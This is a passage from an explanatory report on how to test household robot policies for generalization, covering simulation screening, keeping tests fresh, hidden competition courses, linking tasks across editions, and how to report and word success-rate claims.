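Using simulation to find weaknesses requires the least evidence, because a false alarm wastes only a few real trials. If the simulated robot fails when the counter is dark, the team can run 20 real trials with a dark counter and 20 with a light one. That will usually reveal a drop in success rate from 80% to 40%, but not one from 80% to 70%. The team can't conclude, though, that the robot has no weaknesses just because the simulation shows none. Simulated trials with perfect depth sensing would never have exposed the trouble with mirrors.

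Screening is riskier, because the team may never find out that it discarded its best policy. To check the simulated ranking of 12 versions of its policy, the team could pick six from across the ranking, including some near the bottom, and run each 40 times, spread over several real kitchens that weren't used to build the simulator. With so few trials, it can detect only large errors in the order, so it should use simulation to discard only the clearly weak versions. It should repeat the check whenever it changes the type of policy. It also has to keep the simulator's test arrangements out of training, since small policies trained on nearby examples came close to the best published score on SimplerEnv.

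Training each policy on a few simulated demonstrations can make screening in the simulator more accurate. In the comparison of three simulators, this raised REALM's average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, REALM was worse at showing which changes did the most harm than it had been with none. The researchers compared these amounts using the same real results, so the improvement needs to be confirmed in new trials, just as the tuned navigation simulator did.

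For a claim about homes, simulation can at most supplement the real sample. Sedlacek and colleagues mention a method called SureSim, which combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones. A simple way to do this is to correct the simulated result by the error found in the homes tested both ways:

estimate = simulated rate in all scanned homes + (real rate − simulated rate) in the homes tested both ways.

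Suppose the team scans 200 randomly drawn homes, simulates the robot in all of them, and runs real tests in 30. In those 30 homes, the success rate is 75% in simulation and 60% in reality, so the simulation overestimates success by 15 percentage points. Subtracting this from the simulated rate of 73% across all 200 homes gives an estimate of 58% for the city.

The extra homes narrow the margin of error only if the simulator can predict which homes are difficult. With a ρ of 0.2, as before, the 30 real homes alone give a margin of 9.0 points. If real and simulated success rates correlate at 0.8 across homes, the margin falls to 6.3 points. At a correlation of 0.5, the simulation doesn't change the margin, and at 0.3 it widens the margin to 10.4 points. These figures assume that simulated rates vary as much between homes as real ones, and that the team runs enough simulated trials to make chance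 variation in those rates negligible.

SIMPLER, REALM, RoboLab and X2Real report how well simulated and real results agree across policies or tasks, not across homes, so the team would have to measure the correlation across homes itself. It would also need permission to scan another 170 homes. Gervet and colleagues took a few hours to scan and digitize one house, and Li and colleagues found that modelling furniture with moving parts, such as cabinets, took more human effort than any other part of building a scene. If the team had access to that many homes, it would probably be better to spend the time testing the real robot in some of them.

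## Renewing the test and reporting what it supports

After its first test, the counter-clearing team has 30 households that know the routine. Going back to them next year would save weeks of letters and phone calls, but the result would be weaker evidence of generalization, because the engineers will have watched 390 videos from those kitchens and spent a year fixing whatever went wrong in them.

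### How a good test wears out

Test homes stop being unfamiliar once developers have studied recordings from them. Developers can also tune their policies to the test scores without seeing the homes. Once people know what a test involves, they can record training data that resembles it.

This happened with the Robot Olympics, a public list of difficult tasks for robots. Its author expected tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots managed them within months using only cameras, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The author explained that developers train a model on recordings of someone steering the robot through a task hundreds of times. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) put the average success rate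 on these tasks at about 52% and found no demonstration that the key-turning skill carried over to other locks. The robots learned hard tasks quickly, but that is not evidence that they could do them elsewhere.

Selective publication distorts the record even when every test is sound. Suppose ten companies each have a robot that would succeed in 55% of attempts across the city, and each company tests its robot in a separate set of 30 homes. With an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the best of the ten results will be about seven percentage points too high on average. If only the company with the best result publishes, readers will expect a success rate of about 62%.

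### Old items and narrow conditions

Reusing the same test items seems to do less harm than testing in too narrow a range of conditions. In the redraw experiments by Jiang and colleagues, new items hardly changed the scores, but more varied block positions lowered them.

Fixed items become a serious weakness, however, once someone collects training data close to them, as Jiang and colleagues did for SimplerEnv.

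A team that replaces its 30 homes every year can still make its test narrower. Staff may stop approaching streets where parking is difficult, or operators may quietly drop instructions that always confuse the robot. The team should compare each new sample with the first on counter height, number of items, type of home and wording of instructions.

### Ways to renew a test

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
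|---|---|---|
| Sealed homes and objects | Practice on the test material beforehand | The robot's cameras record the material during the trials |
| Fresh draw from the same population | Tuning to particular homes | The new homes may be easier or harder by chance |
| Limit on entries | Picking a lucky version | Developers can practise in similar kitchens |
| Stable core of linking tasks | Mistaking easier homes for better robots | Developers can rehearse the core |
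| Retirement rules | Keeping exposed or uninformative items | Comparisons with older results become harder |

A fresh random draw is the best of these remedies for estimating a success rate. Developers who study last year's homes can then raise their score only with changes that also help in other homes in the city, which is what the test should reward. But the team has to pay for all the visits again.

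Limiting the number of entries has only a modest effect. Suppose a developer runs several equally good versions in the same 30 homes, and a difficult home is equally difficult for all of them. Picking the best of two versions overstates its success rate by about 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for the best of ten and 5.6 for the best of 100. Deliberately tuning a version to the test conditions could overstate its success rate by much more.

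Cost often limits real-world testing. In the HomeRobot competition, which its organizer describes in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, teams submitted code for the organizers to run. About 60 teams entered, but the organizers tested only three entries on a real robot, in an apartment Meta had built for the purpose.

The team should retire a home from the test once engineers have seen footage of it or anyone has recorded training data there. It should retire a task when nearly every policy succeeds or nearly every policy fails, because the task no longer distinguishes between them. A few retired tasks are worth repeating occasionally. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (Matamoros, Seib and Paulus, 2019) reports that organizers of this annual competition for household robots noticed in 2013 that many robots were failing at tasks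 the organizers had considered more or less solved.

All this makes a test a continuing expense. Lai and colleagues list rotating hidden tests, tracking versions and running leaderboards among the costs of maintaining a benchmark. They argue that automation often shifts costs to this kind of work instead of removing them.

### Competitions that hide the course

RoboCup@Home publishes its rules months ahead but keeps its test apartment secret until the teams arrive. Under the 2026 rules (Hart, Moriarty and colleagues, *RoboCup@Home Rules & Regulations*, 2026), the apartment resembles a typical home in the host country, and organizers may turn a couch or block a passage between tests. The robots handle objects from a published list, similar objects that aren't on it, and some completely unknown objects.

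The teams also get one or two setup days when they can map the apartment and borrow objects for training, so the apartment is no longer strictly unfamiliar when the tests start. Tests in public places that the teams don't know beforehand are closer to tests in unfamiliar environments. At the German Open in March 2026, the winning team's robots worked both in the simulated apartment and in an unfamiliar restaurant, according to the University of Bonn's *Bonn's Domestic Service Robots Defend Their Title* (2026).

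The US defence research agency DARPA was stricter in its Subterranean Challenge, in which groups of robots searched tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for hidden objects. According to DARPA, only authorized staff could enter the course before, during or after a run. DARPA's *SubT Finals Artifacts Specification* listed the types of object in advance, so the challenge tested robots in new places but not on new kinds of object.

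In the prize run of the 2021 final, the course held 40 objects and each team could submit 45 reports. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) notes that this gave teams a strong reason to avoid false detections. Two teams tied for first with 23 points, and the other six scored between 2 and 18, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

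According to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), all the runs in the final, including two preliminary ones, used the same course. Teams could therefore have used what they learned in earlier runs to do better in the run that decided the prize. However well the organizers hid the course, results from it alone also can't show how well the robots would do in other caves.

In the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, robots with remote operators performed eight tasks in a mock disaster zone. Organizers withheld exact details of the course so that teams couldn't preprogram their robots, according to New Atlas, but the teams walked through the course a few days earlier (Crowe, 2015, *Watch 4 Robots Conquer a DARPA Finals Test Course*). Each day also included a surprise task, such as throwing an electrical switch or moving a plug (NASA JPL, *RoboSimian Drives, Walks and Drills in Robotics Finals*),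 which tested the robots on a new task in a place the teams had already seen.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a test is any good. DARPA warned that the rules of the Robotics Challenge would stay secret and could change until the end. Popular Science complained in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) that only one of the eight tasks originally proposed survived intact. For example, robots no longer had to climb into a vehicle, because teams could load them before the clock started. DARPA may have had good reasons for such changes, but outsiders couldn't debate them beforehand.

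Errors in a hidden test can also go unnoticed. Because LIBERO-PRO's files were public, outsiders discovered that it could give policies the wrong instruction. If the files had been sealed, the low scores might have been mistaken for evidence of poor generalization.

Outsiders also have to trust whoever runs a closed test. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* praises NVIDIA for running every evaluation on its RoboLab leaderboard itself, because this stops anyone from submitting made-up results. But the leaderboard covers few models, and NVIDIA's newest model ranks first. An independent group would be better placed to rule out favouritism, though the ranking isn't evidence of it.

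Organizers can avoid much of the loss by publishing the details later. A description of the Subterranean final's course, with a difficulty rating for every sector, appeared after the event. The kitchen team could publish its task card, scoring rules and sampling method before the test, and keep only the addresses and photographs sealed. An outside auditor would have access to everything from the start. After the test, the team could release the videos, with the residents' permission, and retire those homes from future tests.

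### When scores rise between editions

In the 2013 trials of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, three of 16 teams earned more than half the available points. In the 2015 finals, 10 of 23 did, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, which also describes the finals as much harder. The robots had probably improved, but the tasks, the rules and the set of teams had all changed, so the scores can't show by how much.

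RoboCup@Home's scores are even harder to interpret. The best navigation score rose from 23.5% of the available points in 2015 to 62.0% in 2016, while the best manipulation score fell from 42.5% to 26.3%, and then to 6.0% on a different test in 2017. Matamoros, Seib and colleagues (2019), in *RoboCup@Home*, warn that organizers adjust the rules, scoring and difficulty every year, so the scores can't measure overall progress. Some changes are unrelated to measurement, such as when organizers dropped a breakfast-serving task to improve the schedule (Ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of rulebook*).

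LAGR, an earlier DARPA program for off-road vehicles, had a good way to compare results across changing courses. Teams sent their software to government testers, who ran it on identical vehicles over courses that changed from month to month. The testers also ran the same baseline software on each course and divided each team's speed by the baseline speed. NIST, the US standards institute, reports 27 tests in all. By the end of the first phase, all eight teams were faster than the baseline, at 1.2 to 2.2 times its speed. Dividing by the baseline speed corrects for a course's difficulty only if difficult ground slows all the software in the same proportion.

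The kitchen team can link its editions in a similar way. It keeps a set of linking tasks, such as clearing 20 fixed arrangements in its own test kitchen, and runs them every year under the same conditions. Engineers may not practise on them. Suppose the team tests a new policy in 30 new homes a year later and gets these invented results:

| | First edition, old policy | Second edition, new policy |
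|---|---|---|
| Linking tasks | 50% | 60% |
| Sampled homes | 55% | 70% |

The Rasch model can separate the two causes of the 15-point rise in homes by comparing the log-odds of success:

gain on linking tasks = ln(60 ÷ 40) − ln(50 ÷ 50) = 0.41

gain in homes = ln(70 ÷ 30) − ln(55 ÷ 45) = 0.65.

The linking tasks are the same in both years, so under the model, the gain of 0.41 comes from a better robot and the remaining 0.24 from easier homes. In the first year's homes, the new policy's log-odds would have been ln(55 ÷ 45) + 0.41 = 0.61, which is a success rate of 65%. About ten percentage points of the rise therefore come from the robot and five from the homes.

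This split is rough. The margin of error is about 12 points on the 15-point rise and, with 200 linking trials per edition, nearly ten on the ten-point gain. The calculation also assumes that the robot improved as much in homes as on the linking tasks. That assumption would be wrong if engineers had rehearsed the linking tasks or if the new policy had improved mainly at handling objects absent from those tasks.

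The team can check this by running the old policy in the new homes, in matched pairs with the new one. If the calculation is right, the old policy should succeed in about 61% of trials. If it succeeds in 69%, the new policy is hardly better in homes, and its gain on the linking tasks probably came from practice or chance. The old policy can't have been tuned to the new homes, because the team froze it a year earlier, but the team has to keep a robot and computer that can still run it.

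### Epoch AI's assessment

Rivière and Denain's assessment, published in February 2026, shows what outsiders need from such reports. They reviewed 14 industrial, household and navigation tasks for reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new places and objects. They then put each task in one of five classes, from "early research stage" to "production deployment".

Rivière and Denain defined cleaning a kitchen as loading and starting the dishwasher, cleaning and storing items, and removing debris from cooking surfaces. Robots from several companies had done parts of this job, but none had done all of it. Figure's robot loaded a dishwasher only about 40% slower than a person, but hadn't been shown doing so in new kitchens. They therefore put the task in the second-lowest class, "significant limits in lab".

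The most useful part of their method is judging transfer separately from reliability. They write, "Unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed." With separate judgments, a reader can see that a robot that works well in one kitchen may be untested in others.

Their reliability figures vary in quality because companies publish so little. Their figure of over 99% for some warehouse robots comes from interviews with roboticists. For underwater inspection, they infer a rate well above 99% from years of commercial use. But a company might keep using a less reliable robot if people can rescue it cheaply, or if it works only at easy sites.

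A report also needs a date, because later tests can add evidence. Rivière and Denain's assessment found no sign that Figure's tidying skills transferred to new locations, but seven months later the company tested those skills in 30 rented homes.

### Deployment-evidence cards

*Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, a 2026 proposal by Ando from Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, recommends that every robotics paper include a short "deployment-evidence card". The card would report the success rate without human intervention, the median and 95th-percentile completion times, the setup time, the number and type of interventions, and the operator's workload. It would also cover computing delays, energy use, safety monitors and software updates.

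Many robotics papers don't report how much human help the robot needed. If an engineer restarts the robot five times a day, the success rate may look excellent, but a family without an engineer couldn't use the robot. Ando also asks researchers to write "not measured" where they have no evidence, so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a good one.

The card has no field for how the researchers chose their sites, so a company could complete it after testing only in its founder's flat. The card also needs entries for refusals, similarity to the training data and results at each site. The proposal contains no new data, and Ando acknowledges that nobody has yet shown on a large scale that such evidence predicts how a robot will perform after deployment.

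### The report on the kitchen test

The kitchen team's report adds the missing entries. The figures that haven't appeared before are also invented.

| Entry | Kitchen test |
|---|---|
| Claim | Clears the counter as the resident asks, within the time limit and without help |
| Population | Homes in one city on weekday evenings |
| Sampling | Random draw within four strata; 30 of 120 eligible households agreed |
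| Novelty | No robot recordings from any of the homes; 12% of items were products found in the training data |
| Adaptation | Policy frozen before the draw; four camera recalibrations |
| Overall result | 226 successes in 390 trials; 55% after weighting, with a 95% interval of 46% to 64% |
| Results per home | From 2 to 13 successes in 13 trials; full list attached |
| Speed | Median of 3.6 minutes per successful trial |
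| Interventions | Human help in 11 trials and safety stops in 18, all counted as failures |
| Other failures | 58 missed grasps, 41 items in the wrong place, 36 trials out of time |
| Excluded trials | Nine cancelled and repeated: two power cuts, seven blocked robots |
| Other tests of this policy | One pilot in eight homes, results attached |
| Not measured | Performance over months of use, energy use, homes that refused |

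To discourage selective publication, the team should register the test with an outsider before the first trial and promise to publish the result, whatever it is. The report should name the software version, because the 55% success rate may not apply if the company updates the policy a month later. Running the linking tasks again takes little effort and can catch a large drop, but only new trials in homes can measure the new version's success rate.

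The team could summarize its result in one sentence:

"In autumn 2026, version 3 of our policy cleared the kitchen counter as asked in 55% of weekday-evening attempts (95% interval 46% to 64%), in homes in this city whose residents agreed to a test (30 of the 120 we asked)."

The evidence justifies this wording, because it limits the claim to the households, times and software version that the test covered.

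The claim "Our robot can clear the counter in 55% of homes it has never seen" is too broad. It covers homes in other cities and households that refused to take part. It also treats 55% as a share of homes, when it is the share of attempts that succeeded. The robot succeeded at least twice in every home it visited.

The claim "Our robot shows strong zero-shot generalization in real-world kitchens" is too vague. The company could have made it after a success rate of 20% or 90%, and readers can't tell from it that the kitchens were new but the task was not.
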